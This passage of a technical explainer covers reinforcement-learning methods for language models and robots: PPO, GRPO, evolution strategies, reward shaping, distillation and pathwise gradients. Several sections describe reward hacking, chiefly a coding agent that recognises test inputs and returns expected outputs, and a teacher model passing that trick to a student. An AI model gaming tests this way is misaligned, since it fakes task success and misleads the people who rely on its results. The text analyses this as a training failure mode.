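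Schulman and colleagues tested the clip on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. With the clip set at 0.2, the average score was 0.82. Several versions that penalised changes to the policy instead of clipping averaged between 0.62 and 0.74. With neither a clip nor a penalty, the average was −0.39, because on one task training left the policy much worse than random.

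The clip limits how quickly an agent can learn to favour rare actions. If a token has a probability of 0.001, that probability can rise only to 0.0012 before the token's gradient disappears for that batch, however good the token turned out to be. Lambert notes that this can stop a language model from learning key reasoning steps that it initially considers unlikely.

### GRPO: comparing answers with each other

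For a language model, PPO's critic is usually another large language model, which takes up memory and needs training of its own. It also has a difficult job, because there is usually one reward at the end of the answer and the critic has to predict it from every token. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which keeps PPO's clip and drops the critic. The model answers the same question several times, and the average reward of the group is the baseline:

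$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}$$

Suppose the model answers a maths question eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right answer has an advantage of $(1 - 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73$, and each wrong one has $(0 - 0.25)/0.433 = -0.58$. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage, so if a right answer includes a mistaken step that the model later corrects, the tokens in that step also get +1.73.

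If all eight answers are wrong, or all eight are right, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is 0. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out that there is then no gradient, except from a separate penalty that keeps the model close to a reference version of itself. The paper's training program therefore collects samples with nonzero advantages in a buffer and updates the model only once it has a full batch. This saves computation, but the model still learns nothing from a question it never gets right.

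*DeepSeekMath* trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 144,000 questions, using 64 answers per question. This raised the model's score from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a harder set.

GRPO's baseline slightly breaks the independence rule, because the mean includes each answer's own reward. This alone is harmless, since it only shrinks the expected gradient by a constant factor, 7/8 for a group of eight. Lambert shows that REINFORCE Leave One Out, which uses the mean reward of the *other* answers as the baseline, gives the same advantages up to that factor.

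Dividing by the standard deviation is more questionable, since it changes how much each question counts. A single right answer out of eight gets an advantage of +2.65, while four right answers out of eight get +1 each. Lambert reports that Liu and colleagues proposed removing the division because it favours questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. But removing it gives less weight to hard questions with one or two successes, which may be the ones most worth learning from.

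### Perturbing the parameters instead

REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO treat the reward as a black box but differentiate the policy. *Evolution strategies* don't differentiate anything. They add random noise to the model's parameters, run the altered model, record its reward, and repeat this many times. Then they move the parameters towards the noise that went with high rewards:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} Z_n\,\varepsilon_n$$

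Here $\varepsilon_n$ is the noise for the $n$-th altered model, and $Z_n$ is that model's reward after subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, as in GRPO.

This is the score-function estimator again, but the "action" is now the entire set of parameters, drawn from a normal distribution centred on $\theta$. The gradient of that action's log-probability is proportional to the noise. The estimator doesn't use the log-probabilities of the model's own actions, so the policy can be a black box too.

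The cart that gets two pushes of size $\theta$ earns a reward of $-(2\theta-3)^2$, so the true gradient at $\theta=1$ is 4. The agent can estimate this gradient by adding noise of ±0.1 to $\theta$. The reward is −0.64 at $\theta=1.1$ and −1.44 at $\theta=0.9$. Multiplying each reward by the sign of its noise (+1 or −1), averaging the results, and dividing by 0.1 gives 4, without differentiating the cart, the reward or the policy. The noise must be large enough to change what the agent does. If the cart accepts only "left" and "right" and goes right whenever $\theta$ is above 0, then 0.9 and 1.1 earn the same reward and the estimate is zero.

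In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) trained all the parameters of language models with up to 8 billion parameters, using only 30 altered models per step. Earlier work had used 10,000 or more per step for networks with at most a few million parameters. Many researchers had assumed that this method would be hopeless for language models, because random noise in billions of dimensions should mostly miss any useful direction. The models were trained on Countdown, a task that involves combining given numbers to reach a target, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. Each altered model always chose its most likely next token, so all the exploration came from the noise in the parameters.

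| Model | Before training | PPO | GRPO, best of two group sizes | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 10.0% | 20.1% | 32.5% | 60.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 31.2% | 55.1% | 54.2% | 66.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.4% | 11.2% | 14.5% | 16.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1% | 42.8% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

Evolution strategies beat PPO and GRPO on all seven models that Qiu and colleagues tried, sometimes by a lot. They used the same settings for every evolution strategies run but tuned PPO and GRPO separately for each experiment, so the comparison doesn't obviously favour their method. But they tested only small models on a single arithmetic puzzle. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) compares evolution strategies with GRPO and, according to its title, finds that they match in accuracy. *ESSAM* (2026) combines evolution strategies with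 a technique for reducing overfitting and applies them to mathematical reasoning, but it still describes PPO and GRPO as the mainstream methods. It seems safe to conclude that evolution strategies can train language models of this size, but it is too early to say that they are generally better.

Qiu and colleagues also claim that evolution strategies are less prone to reward hacking, because the method optimises the average reward of a group of nearby models, and a group is harder to fit to a loophole than a single model. This is plausible for loopholes that only work with very precise parameter values. I expect it to help much less with loopholes that work across the whole group, such as a gap in a test suite that any competent model can find.

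### What the update reinforces

*DeepSeekMath* compares these methods with supervised training by writing each gradient as $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ of some text, multiplied by a "gradient coefficient". In supervised training on text that people have selected, the coefficient is always 1. In GRPO, the model generates the text itself, and the coefficient depends on the advantage. The gradient of the log-probability is the direction that makes the text more likely, and it depends only on the policy. The reward affects only the coefficient, which determines how far to move along that direction and whether to move forwards or backwards.

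Suppose a coding agent attempts a task eight times and passes the tests twice, once with a correct program and once with a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. Both successful attempts earn a reward of 1, so both have an advantage of +1.73, and the update makes the actions in both more likely. Replacing the test program with a list of the same eight rewards, two ones and six zeros in the same order, would produce the same update.

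Some of what the update reinforces is incidental. If the successful attempts happened to begin with a cheerful remark, the remark becomes more likely too. This tends to average out over many episodes, because cheerful remarks turn up in failures about as often. Williams described REINFORCE as working essentially by measuring the correlation between variations in behaviour and variations in reward. Recognising the test inputs keeps being reinforced because it correlates with higher reward. The update reinforces any behaviour that reliably earns high reward, regardless of why it is rewarded.

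## What does learning from sampled rewards cost?

The score-function estimate is right on average, but any single estimate can be far off, and averaging out the errors may take a huge number of episodes. That number depends mainly on how many choices the agent makes per episode and how often it succeeds.

### More choices, more noise

Suppose a cart makes 100 choices between left and right. It receives a reward of 1 if the first choice is "right" and 0 otherwise, so the other 99 choices don't affect the reward. A single parameter sets the probability of choosing right, which is the same at every step and starts at 0.5. The true gradient of the expected reward is 0.25.

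Each "right" adds 0.5 to the sum of log-probability derivatives, and each "left" subtracts 0.5. When the cart receives its reward, the gradient estimate is 0.5 from the choice that mattered, plus 99 random contributions of ±0.5 from the choices that didn't. The standard deviation of the estimates is 0.25 with one choice per episode and 3.5 with 100 choices, which is 14 times the true gradient. Reducing the typical error to a tenth of the gradient takes 100 episodes with one choice and about 20,000 with 100 choices. Subtracting a baseline of 0.5 from the reward roughly halves the variance in the 100-choice case, but the variance still grows with the number of choices.

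*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) gives a general bound on how the variance of the gradient estimate grows with the number of steps $H$ (the horizon). If the total reward always lies between 0 and 1, the variance grows at most in proportion to $H$, as long as no single step's log-probability gradient is too large on average. If the agent collects rewards at every step, the standard upper bounds grow as $H^3$, because the total reward can be $H$ times larger and the variance depends on its square. In the paper's own control tasks, the true gradient also grew with the horizon, which offsets some of the extra noise.

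*Agentic ESOpt* (2026), which trains language-model agents with evolution strategies, derives the same roughly linear growth for policy gradients. Evolution strategies avoid this source of noise because they perturb the parameters once per episode rather than sampling a new action at every step. But the paper doesn't claim that task length has no effect on them, since rewards may become rarer or less informative in longer tasks.

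Group baselines also work less well on long tasks. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) cites several studies in which reinforcement learning became less stable as language agents interacted with their environment for longer. GRPO compares each attempt with the average reward of its group. This is reasonable when every attempt is a single answer to the same question, but after ten tool calls, one attempt may be nearly finished while another has no realistic chance of success. The group average is then a poor estimate of the reward either attempt is likely to receive from that point.

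### Finding the action that mattered

In the cart example, the training program gives the 99 irrelevant choices the same credit as the one that earned the reward. Only repeated attempts can separate that choice from the others, and this takes longer if the agent usually fails later for some other reason.

Li (2026), in *The Variance of Thought*, analyses this for environments that have no randomness of their own. All the variation in the return then comes from the policy's choices, and it enters at particular states that Li calls critical forks. Suppose a coding agent reaches such a fork and has to choose which file to edit. The wrong file always leads to failure. The right file leads to 50 more steps, each of which the agent gets right with probability 0.9, and one slip ruins the result. The chance of success after the *right* choice is therefore

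$$P = 0.9^{50} \approx 0.005$$

The difference between the two choices is $P$, but the noise in a single attempt is about $\sqrt{P}$, so the signal-to-noise ratio is also about $\sqrt{P}$, or 0.07. The number of attempts needed to detect the difference grows as $1/P$, which here is nearly 200. Li finds that restarting from the fork itself takes the same number of attempts.

A critic can avoid this problem because it can learn from later predictions without waiting for final successes. But its errors must be small relative to the true chance of success. An error of 0.01 is harmless when that chance is 0.5, but it hides a chance of 0.005. Li therefore suggests training the critic to predict the logarithm of the value.

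### Nothing to learn from until something works

If an agent never succeeds, more averaging doesn't help. Suppose a model answers a question correctly once in 1,000 attempts, and GRPO samples eight answers at a time. All eight are wrong in 99.2% of groups, and those groups produce no gradient. Even with 64 answers per group, 94% of groups contain no correct answer.

A model that fails every attempt learns nothing from a pass-or-fail reward, whereas in supervised learning a label gives the strongest correction when the model is most wrong.

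REINFORCE and GRPO can only reinforce behaviour that the policy samples, so the policy must first succeed by chance. This is the problem of *exploration*. Engineers therefore usually start from a model that already succeeds occasionally. For language models, this means a model trained on a great deal of human text. They can also begin with easier tasks and move on to harder ones as the model improves.

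### How many bits is a reward worth?

We can put all this in terms of information. One bit is what we learn from a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If the agent passes with probability $p$, a pass-or-fail reward carries on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This is 1 at $p = 0.5$, about 0.08 at 1 in 100, and about 0.011 at 1 in 1,000. A success at 1 in 1,000 is very informative when it comes (about 10 bits), but nearly every episode ends in a failure that everyone expected. A model that improves from 1 success in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 has become a hundred times better, and its reward still carries hardly any information.

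Suppose the task is to learn one number out of 1,000. A label gives the number, which is worth $\log_2 1000 \approx 10$ bits, so one example is enough. A learner that can only guess and be told "right" or "wrong" needs about 500 guesses on average, even if it never repeats one. *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, a blog post, reports finding the predicted gap in 60 training runs on a memorisation task of this kind. Guessing is so slow because each "wrong" rules out only one number. If the replies were "higher" or "lower", they would still carry at most one bit each, but ten guesses would be enough because each reply would halve the remaining numbers.

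*LoRA Without Regret*, published in 2025 by the AI company Thinking Machines, applies the argument to policy gradients. The update contains a number for every parameter, but the reward affects it only through the advantage, which is a single number. If the advantage can take $B$ different values, it carries at most $\log_2 B$ bits, however large the model is.

In one experiment, Thinking Machines trained a model on about 10,000 maths problems with 32 answers each. At one bit per answer, the rewards provided at most 320,000 bits of information. The company predicted that such training would need very few parameters, and tested this with LoRA, a technique that freezes the model and trains a small set of added parameters. The smallest version for an 8-billion-parameter model adds about 3 million, and training only those worked as well as training the whole model.

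*sft v rl* (2025), a blog post on the debate that followed, points out that even 320,000 bits is too high, because several answers to the same question reveal overlapping information. If 32 attempts produce $M$ different final answers and only one answer can be correct, there are $M+1$ possibilities, since either one of the $M$ is right or none is. The rewards therefore provide at most $\log_2 33$, or about 5 bits, per problem, and about 50,000 bits for all 10,000 problems.

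In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord compares this with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token of existing text. He estimates that each token provides up to 16 bits of information early in pretraining and about 3 bits for most of it. A reasoning episode of more than 10,000 tokens ends in a single pass-or-fail reward, so it provides less than 0.0001 bits per token. He guesses that an episode has about a million tokens when an agent works on a task that takes people over an hour, so each token provides roughly a millionth as much information as in pretraining.

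Ord cautions that these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that it may learn less. Some information is also much more useful than other information, and the exact wording of a hastily written internet comment is of very little use. His best guess is that reinforcement learning can still make a model extremely good at the tasks it trains on, but that its abilities will lack breadth.

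### Why a few bits can change a lot

Reinforcement learning can improve a language model a lot with a tiny update, which is surprising given these figures. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) froze Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, and trained only 13 added parameters, which take up 26 bytes. Training them with GRPO raised the model's score on the school maths problems in GSM8K from 76% to 91%. Supervised training of the same parameters on worked solutions raised it to only 83%. With 120 parameters, GRPO reached 95% and supervised training reached 84%.

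Part of the 15-point gain may come from how the model was prompted or presented its answers rather than from better reasoning, since the same untrained model scores 88.2% on GSM8K under a different set-up elsewhere in the paper. The results on harder problems are more convincing. Across six maths benchmarks, training 13 parameters raised the average score from 40.3% to 50.1%, while training every parameter raised it to 55.2%.

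Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge it needed, and that training mostly changed its style, for example by making it write longer solutions. That would be consistent with the bit counts, because the reward needs to supply only about 10 bits to select one of 1,000 approaches the model learned in pretraining. Teaching it any of those approaches from nothing would take far more.

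They also argue that the bits in a reward are more relevant to the task. A worked solution contains thousands of details, and supervised training teaches the model to copy them all, including the author's phrasing. With rewards, irrelevant details tend to cancel out. Counting bits therefore exaggerates the advantage of supervised learning when we only care about one task.

The evidence is limited to maths, and Morris and colleagues note that the Qwen models may have seen similar problems in pretraining. A Llama model barely improved with fewer than five parameters and needed about 500 to reach 85%. None of this helps with a task where the model never succeeds.

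### Training the same code with and without a gradient

*Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward* (Capone, 2026) compares learning from rewards with learning from gradients on the same task and data. Most such comparisons also change the task or the data. One network, the speaker, receives a few examples of coloured grids before and after a transformation, such as a rotation followed by a change of colour. It produces a message of eight symbols from an alphabet of 32 symbols that initially have no meaning. A second network, the executor, receives only the message and a new grid, and must produce the transformed grid. The executor learns from the correct grids by ordinary supervised training throughout.

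Only the speaker's feedback varies. In the reward version, the speaker learns by REINFORCE from how well the executor did, comparing four messages per episode. In the surrogate-gradient version, it sends the same kind of symbols, but the training program passes an approximate derivative of the executor's error back through them. In the continuous version, it sends real-valued vectors instead of symbols, so it receives the exact gradient. Capone tested all three on 100 three-step transformations not seen in training, and counted an answer as correct only if the whole grid was right.

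| Training of the speaker | Reward | Surrogate gradient | Continuous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision trained separately, easy transformations first | 15.8% | 19.1% | 19.2% |
| Vision trained separately, all transformations from the start | 2.3% | 18.4–19.3% | not compared here |
| Vision learned through the messages | 1.7% | 7.7% | not compared here |

In the best conditions, the speaker trained on rewards did nearly as well as the continuous version trained with gradients, with a gap of 3.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 5.6). But it needed much more help to get there. It did badly if it had to learn to process images at the same time, though that comparison rests on only two runs of each kind. It also did badly if the easy transformations didn't come first, whereas the order made no difference to the gradient-trained speaker.

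The second failure happened because the speaker had come to send nearly the same message for every input. The executor then learned to ignore the message, after which no change to it could earn a higher reward. Giving each symbol separate credit didn't fix this, but adding a term to the speaker's objective to favour different messages for different inputs did, raising the score from 2.3% to 15.0%.

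This is a small system with invented tasks, so the percentages won't carry over to large language models. But it shows that a correct reward can still fail to train the agent. To address this, Capone added something to the objective, as designers often do.

### Paying for progress

The most obvious way to speed up learning is to reward the agent before it finishes, which is called *reward shaping*. Suppose a robot starts ten steps from a door and gets a reward of 1 if it reaches the door within 100 steps. A robot that moves at random will rarely find the door, so the designer adds a reward of 0.1 for every step towards it.

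Walking straight to the door now earns $1 + 10\times 0.1 = 2$. But stepping forwards and backwards for the whole episode earns $50\times 0.1 = 5$, because half the steps are towards the door and there is no penalty for stepping away. The best policy is to go back and forth and reach the door on the last step. With 55 steps forwards and 45 back, this earns $1 + 55\times 0.1 = 6.5$. The designer added the reward of 0.1 per step towards the door to help the robot find it, but this also gives the robot a reason to delay getting there.

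*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) describes two cases where this happened. Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for progress towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, so it learned to ride in small circles near the start. Another team rewarded a simulated footballer for touching the ball, and it learned to stand next to the ball and touch it as often as possible.

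Ng, Harada and Russell also found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which is higher for more promising states. The extra reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is the change in potential:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, or 1 if later rewards count in full. Over an episode of $T$ steps, each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so nearly everything cancels:

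$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential is 0 wherever an episode ends, the total bonus is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which is the same for every policy that starts in the same state, so the bonus doesn't change which policy is best.

For the robot, we can set the potential to −0.1 times the distance to the door, with $\gamma = 1$. A step towards the door earns 0.1 and a step away now loses 0.1, so going back and forth earns nothing. Any route to the door earns a total bonus of exactly 1. If time runs out when the robot is four steps away, it has earned 0.6, and resetting the potential to 0 adds the other 0.4. Failed and successful runs get the same total bonus, so the designer's opinion about progress changes when the robot gets feedback but not its objective.

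Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that if an extra reward for moving between states doesn't have this form, it makes the wrong policy best in some environment with some original reward. It may still be harmless in a particular task, but the designer has to check.

The guarantee concerns the best policy, which an agent that stops learning early may never reach. A misleading potential can also slow learning by encouraging the agent to explore in the wrong places. The ideal potential would be the true expected return from each state, which a critic tries to learn. The critic's formula for the advantage, $r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$, is the reward plus a shaping term that uses $V$ as the potential.

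Capone tried rewarding the speaker only for the parts of the grid that the transformation changed, since the executor can get the rest right just by copying it. The speaker then used about twice as many different messages for the basic operations, but accuracy on the new transformations was 1.9%, no better than before.

### Grading every step

For tasks such as mathematics and coding, designers can instead give *process rewards*, which grade the intermediate steps. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) treats a task as a set of points, some of which must be reached before others. If a task needs 50 points and the agent manages each one with probability 0.9, it earns a final reward in only 0.5% of episodes, while a reward for the first point arrives in 90%.

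*sft v rl* shows that pass-or-fail grades on $T$ separate tokens can carry up to $T$ bits, so the number of bits can grow with the length of the episode. The one-bit limit therefore comes from the choice of reward, not from reinforcement learning itself.

Rewarding individual steps, unlike rewarding only the right final answer, requires the designer to decide what counts as a good step. If the designer lists the steps that earn reward, an agent that finds a different valid route may miss several of them and get a low reward. If every correct step earns reward, the agent can get more by adding correct but useless steps. The designer must also decide whether an agent that makes a mistake and then notices it deserves more or less credit than one that never risks a mistake.

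### Borrowing the judgement of another model

A third source of dense feedback is a stronger model, the teacher. In *on-policy distillation*, the student model writes its own answer, and the teacher computes how likely it would have been to write each token in the same place. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, also from 2025, uses the difference in log-probabilities as the advantage:

$$A_t = \log\pi_{\text{teacher}}(x_t) - \log\pi_{\text{student}}(x_t)$$

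If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher would have given it 0.05, the advantage is $\log 0.1 = -2.3$, and the token becomes less likely. If the teacher would have given it 0.8, the advantage is +0.47.

Thinking Machines trained a model on maths problems with ordinary rewards, which took 70 steps. It then used the trained model as a teacher for a fresh copy of the original, which reached the same performance in fewer than ten steps. The company estimates that this distillation used 50 to 100 times less computation. However, the comparison leaves out the search that produced the teacher. Distillation only passes on strategies the teacher already has, which is much easier than finding them.

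The teacher's scores also measure how closely the student's writing matches what the teacher would write, rather than whether the answer is correct. In one example, a question asked how many ice cubes would be left in a hot frying pan, and the student treated it as pure arithmetic. The teacher gave low scores to the phrases that introduced this approach, but it didn't penalise the wrong final answer, because that answer was entirely predictable from the arithmetic before it. The designer has to hope that training the student to match the teacher leads to correct answers.

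Thinking Machines calls this reward "unhackable", meaning that a student can score well only by doing what the teacher would be likely to do. That rules out tricks the teacher would never use, but it makes the choice of teacher part of the specification. Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues, in *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, say it is still unclear which teacher to use and when its token-by-token scores help or hurt.

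*Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation* (Xu, Sang and colleagues, 2026) recommends using sparse rewards to train a model strong enough to discover better behaviour, then using a teacher's dense scores to pass that behaviour on to a smaller model. This makes good use of scarce test results, but it also passes on the teacher's faults. If the teacher has exploited a gap in the tests by learning to recognise the test inputs and return the expected outputs, the student can learn to do the same without ever running the tests.

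## Can gradients be passed through actions and the environment after all?

Learning from sampled rewards is slow largely because the training program has no information about how the reward would have changed if the action had been slightly different. In some tasks, the program can compute this. The gradient can stop at the action, the environment or the reward, and researchers have methods for passing it through the first two, some exact and some approximate.

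### Moving the randomness out of the way

Suppose a cart starts at position 0 and gets one push, which the policy draws from a normal distribution with mean $\theta$ and standard deviation 1. The reward is $-(x-3)^2$, where $x$ is the cart's final position. We can't differentiate the instruction "draw a number from this distribution". But we can get the same distribution of pushes by drawing noise $\varepsilon$ from a standard normal distribution, which doesn't depend on $\theta$, and computing $x = \theta + \varepsilon$. Now $x$ is an ordinary sum, and its derivative with respect to $\theta$ is 1.

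In general, we write the action as a smooth function $g(\theta,\varepsilon)$ of the parameters and independent noise. If the reward is smooth too, we can swap the average and the derivative:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\bigl[R(g(\theta,\varepsilon))\bigr] = \mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\bigl[\nabla_\theta R(g(\theta,\varepsilon))\bigr]$$

The right-hand side is the *pathwise estimator*. The training program draws the noise, treats it as a constant, and differentiates through the action, the environment and the reward. Machine learning researchers often call this the reparameterisation trick. Mohamed and colleagues trace the estimator to work by Ho and Cao in 1983.

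At $\theta = 1$, the true gradient for the cart is 4. A single pathwise estimate is $4 - 2\varepsilon$, which has a standard deviation of 2. The score-function estimate is $\varepsilon$ multiplied by the difference between the reward and a baseline. With the average reward of −5 as the baseline, it also averages 4, but its standard deviation is about 6.5, so it needs about ten times as many episodes to reach the same accuracy.

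The difference grows with the number of actions. Pushes that don't affect the reward add noise to the score-function estimate but not to the pathwise one, because the derivative of the reward with respect to them is zero. Mohamed and colleagues report that, with normally distributed noise, the variance of the pathwise estimator has an upper limit that depends on how steep the reward is, not on the number of dimensions. A very steep reward can therefore make the pathwise estimator noisier than the score-function one.

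### A reward with a step in it

Now suppose the reward is 1 if $x$ is above 0 and 0 otherwise, with $x = \theta + \varepsilon$ as before. At $\theta = 0$, the cart succeeds half the time. Raising $\theta$ slightly makes success more likely, and the true gradient is the height of the normal curve at its centre:

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.40$$

The pathwise estimate is always 0, because the reward is flat on both sides of the step. The score-function estimate is the reward times $\varepsilon$, which is 0 when the cart fails and $\varepsilon$ when it succeeds. Its average is 0.40, the true gradient. With a baseline of 0.5, its typical error is 0.30 for one episode and 0.03 when averaged over 100.

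Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022) use this example in *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* and point out that the pathwise estimates have no variance. An engineer who judged the estimator by its variance would think it was perfect.

Replacing the step with a steep ramp corrects the pathwise estimate only on average. Suppose the reward rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from −0.005 to 0.005. The derivative is 100 on the ramp and 0 elsewhere, and the cart lands on the ramp about once in 250 episodes, so the average estimate is $100 \times 0.004 = 0.40$, which is correct. But about two-thirds of batches of 100 episodes contain no landing on the ramp and give an estimate of exactly 0, while the rest give 1 or more. Suh and colleagues use the term *empirical bias* for this behaviour, in which an estimator is unbiased in theory but in most batches looks precise and is wrong.

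Robotics simulators often use ramps of this kind to model friction. A narrower ramp makes the simulated friction more realistic but the gradient less reliable.

### Approximate gradients for discrete choices

If the policy chooses from a list, moving the randomness outside the policy isn't enough to let gradients through, because the action is still a step function of the parameters. There are two common approximations.

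*Gumbel-softmax* starts from a way of sampling each option with exactly its softmax probability. We draw a separate $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1 for each option, add the noise $-\log(-\log u)$ to that option's logit, and pick the option with the largest total. The picture classifier had logits of 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog. If the noise is 0.6, −0.2 and 1.2, the totals are 1.6, 2.0 and 1.5, so the sample is "chicken".

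Picking the largest total is the step with no useful derivative. Gumbel-softmax instead divides the totals by a number called the temperature and applies another softmax. At a temperature of 1, this gives a blend of 0.29 cat, 0.44 chicken and 0.27 dog. At 0.1, the blend is about 98% chicken. The blend changes smoothly with the logits, so gradients can pass through it.

The resulting gradient is for a model that outputs blends, while the real model has to choose one option. Lowering the temperature makes the blends closer to single choices, but it also makes the softmax steeper and the gradient estimates noisier. The rest of the system must also accept blends as input, which a neural network can do but a chess program can't, because it needs a single move.

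The *straight-through* estimator keeps the discrete choice. The model passes on its actual sample, and the training program computes the gradient as if the model had passed on its probabilities. In *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*, Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2020) implement this in one line of code: the sample, plus the probabilities, minus a copy of the probabilities that the software treats as a constant. The two probability terms cancel in value, leaving the sample, but the gradient still passes through the term that isn't treated as a constant.

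This can be badly biased. Suppose a policy chooses $b = 1$ with probability $p$ and $b = 0$ otherwise, and earns $-(b-0.6)^2$. Choosing 1 earns −0.16 and choosing 0 earns −0.36, so the best policy always chooses 1. The true gradient with respect to $p$ is the difference between the two rewards, which is 0.2 for every value of $p$. The straight-through estimator uses the slope of the reward at the sampled value, which is −0.8 at $b=1$ and 1.2 at $b=0$. Its average is

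$$-0.8\,p + 1.2\,(1-p) = 1.2 - 2p$$

This is zero at $p = 0.6$ and negative above it, so training settles there and the policy keeps choosing the worse option 40% of the time. The slopes would be right if the policy could choose 0.6 as its action, but it can only choose 0 or 1.

The bias isn't always this harmful: the surrogate gradient in Capone's experiment did about as well as an exact one.

Levy and Ermon instead use the score function for the discrete action and differentiate pathwise through the state. To make this possible, they replace the next state with its average over the possible actions. If a cart moves right by 1 with probability 0.7 and left by 1 with probability 0.3, their approximate cart always moves right by 0.4. They then gradually reduce the policy's randomness, so that the approximation approaches the real system. On four simple control tasks, their method needed 1.7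 to 25 times fewer samples than the methods they compared it with.

### Differentiating the physics

A *differentiable simulator* is a physics program written so that software can compute the derivative of every step. If the actions are forces and the reward is smooth, a training program can pass the gradient from the reward back through the whole simulated episode to the policy.

Contact between objects is one obstacle to passing gradients through the environment. A ball that just clears a wall lands far from one that just hits it, so a tiny change in the throw can make the distance travelled jump. Simulators can remove this jump by treating colliding objects as if there were a spring between them, but a realistic collision needs a very stiff spring, which makes the derivatives very large.

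Suh and colleagues tested this on a task in which one block has to push another to a target over 200 time steps. The pathwise estimator did better with a soft spring, but the score-function estimator did better when the spring was 100 times stiffer. In a tennis-like task, a policy trained with pathwise gradients missed many balls, while one trained with score-function gradients learned to return them.

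Long episodes cause a separate problem, even when every step is smooth. The chain rule multiplies the derivatives of successive steps. If a small change in the state grows by 10% at each step, then after 200 steps it has grown by a factor of

$$1.1^{200} \approx 190 \text{ million}$$

If it shrinks by 10% at each step, the factor is less than one in a billion and the gradient effectively disappears. In a chaotic system, such as a double pendulum, tiny differences in the starting state grow into very different results. The derivative for any one episode can then be enormous, even though the *average* reward changes gently with the parameters. Suh and colleagues found that the pathwise estimates for a double pendulum became noisier than the score-function estimates as the episode got longer. The noise in the score-function estimator also grows with the length of the episode, but it doesn't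 depend on the derivatives of the physics.

One response is to compute both estimates and take a weighted average. The usual rule gives more weight to whichever varies less:

$$\text{weight on pathwise} = \frac{V_{\text{score}}}{V_{\text{score}} + V_{\text{path}}}$$

where $V$ is the variance measured in the batch. In the step example, $V_{\text{path}}$ is 0, so the rule gives all the weight to the estimator that is always wrong. Suh and colleagues therefore added a check that reduces the weight on the pathwise estimate when it is too far from the score-function estimate.

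In *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026) re-ran the earlier experiments and qualified the view, natural for a few years after those results, that detecting discontinuities was the key to using differentiable simulators. They confirmed that the bias is real. In the friction and tennis tasks, training stalled with pathwise gradients alone and with plain variance weighting. But the check that Suh and colleagues had proposed needed a threshold, and its best value ranged from 0.005 to 100 million across tasks.

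Onoda and colleagues replaced it with a test that worked on all of these tasks with the same setting. If a smooth reward varies a lot between samples, its derivative should usually vary too. When the rewards vary much more than the derivatives can account for, as in the step example, the program ignores the pathwise estimate.

They then tested the methods on three standard robotics simulations: balancing a pole on a cart, a one-legged hopper and a four-legged walker called Ant. They made the contacts 50 times stiffer than usual for the hopper and 10 times stiffer for Ant, so that any effect of discontinuities would be more likely to show. Even so, the older discontinuity check did no better than plain variance weighting. Calculating the weights separately for each time step and each component of the action did help, giving the best results on Ant and improving on plain weighting for the hopper.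 On these tasks, the main problem with pathwise gradients was noise rather than hidden bias.

The results from Onoda and colleagues suggest that a task with a lot of contact isn't automatically unsuitable for pathwise gradients. But three benchmarks are too few to draw a conclusion about robotics in general, and they still recommend detecting discontinuities in tasks that clearly have them.

### Differentiating a critic

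If the environment can't be differentiated, the training program can learn a differentiable substitute, such as a critic $Q(s,a)$ that predicts the return from a state and an action. The critic still learns from sampled rewards, but it is a neural network, so the program can calculate how the predicted return changes with the action.

The *deterministic policy gradient* uses this derivative. The policy maps each state directly to a continuous action $\mu_\theta(s)$, and the update follows

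$$\mathbb{E}_s\Bigl[\nabla_a Q(s,a)\big|_{a=\mu_\theta(s)}\;\nabla_\theta\,\mu_\theta(s)\Bigr]$$

The first factor is how the predicted return changes with the action, and the second is how the action changes with the parameters. If the policy pushes a cart with a force of 1.5 and the critic's predicted return rises with force at that point, the update increases the force. REINFORCE would have to try several forces and compare their rewards.

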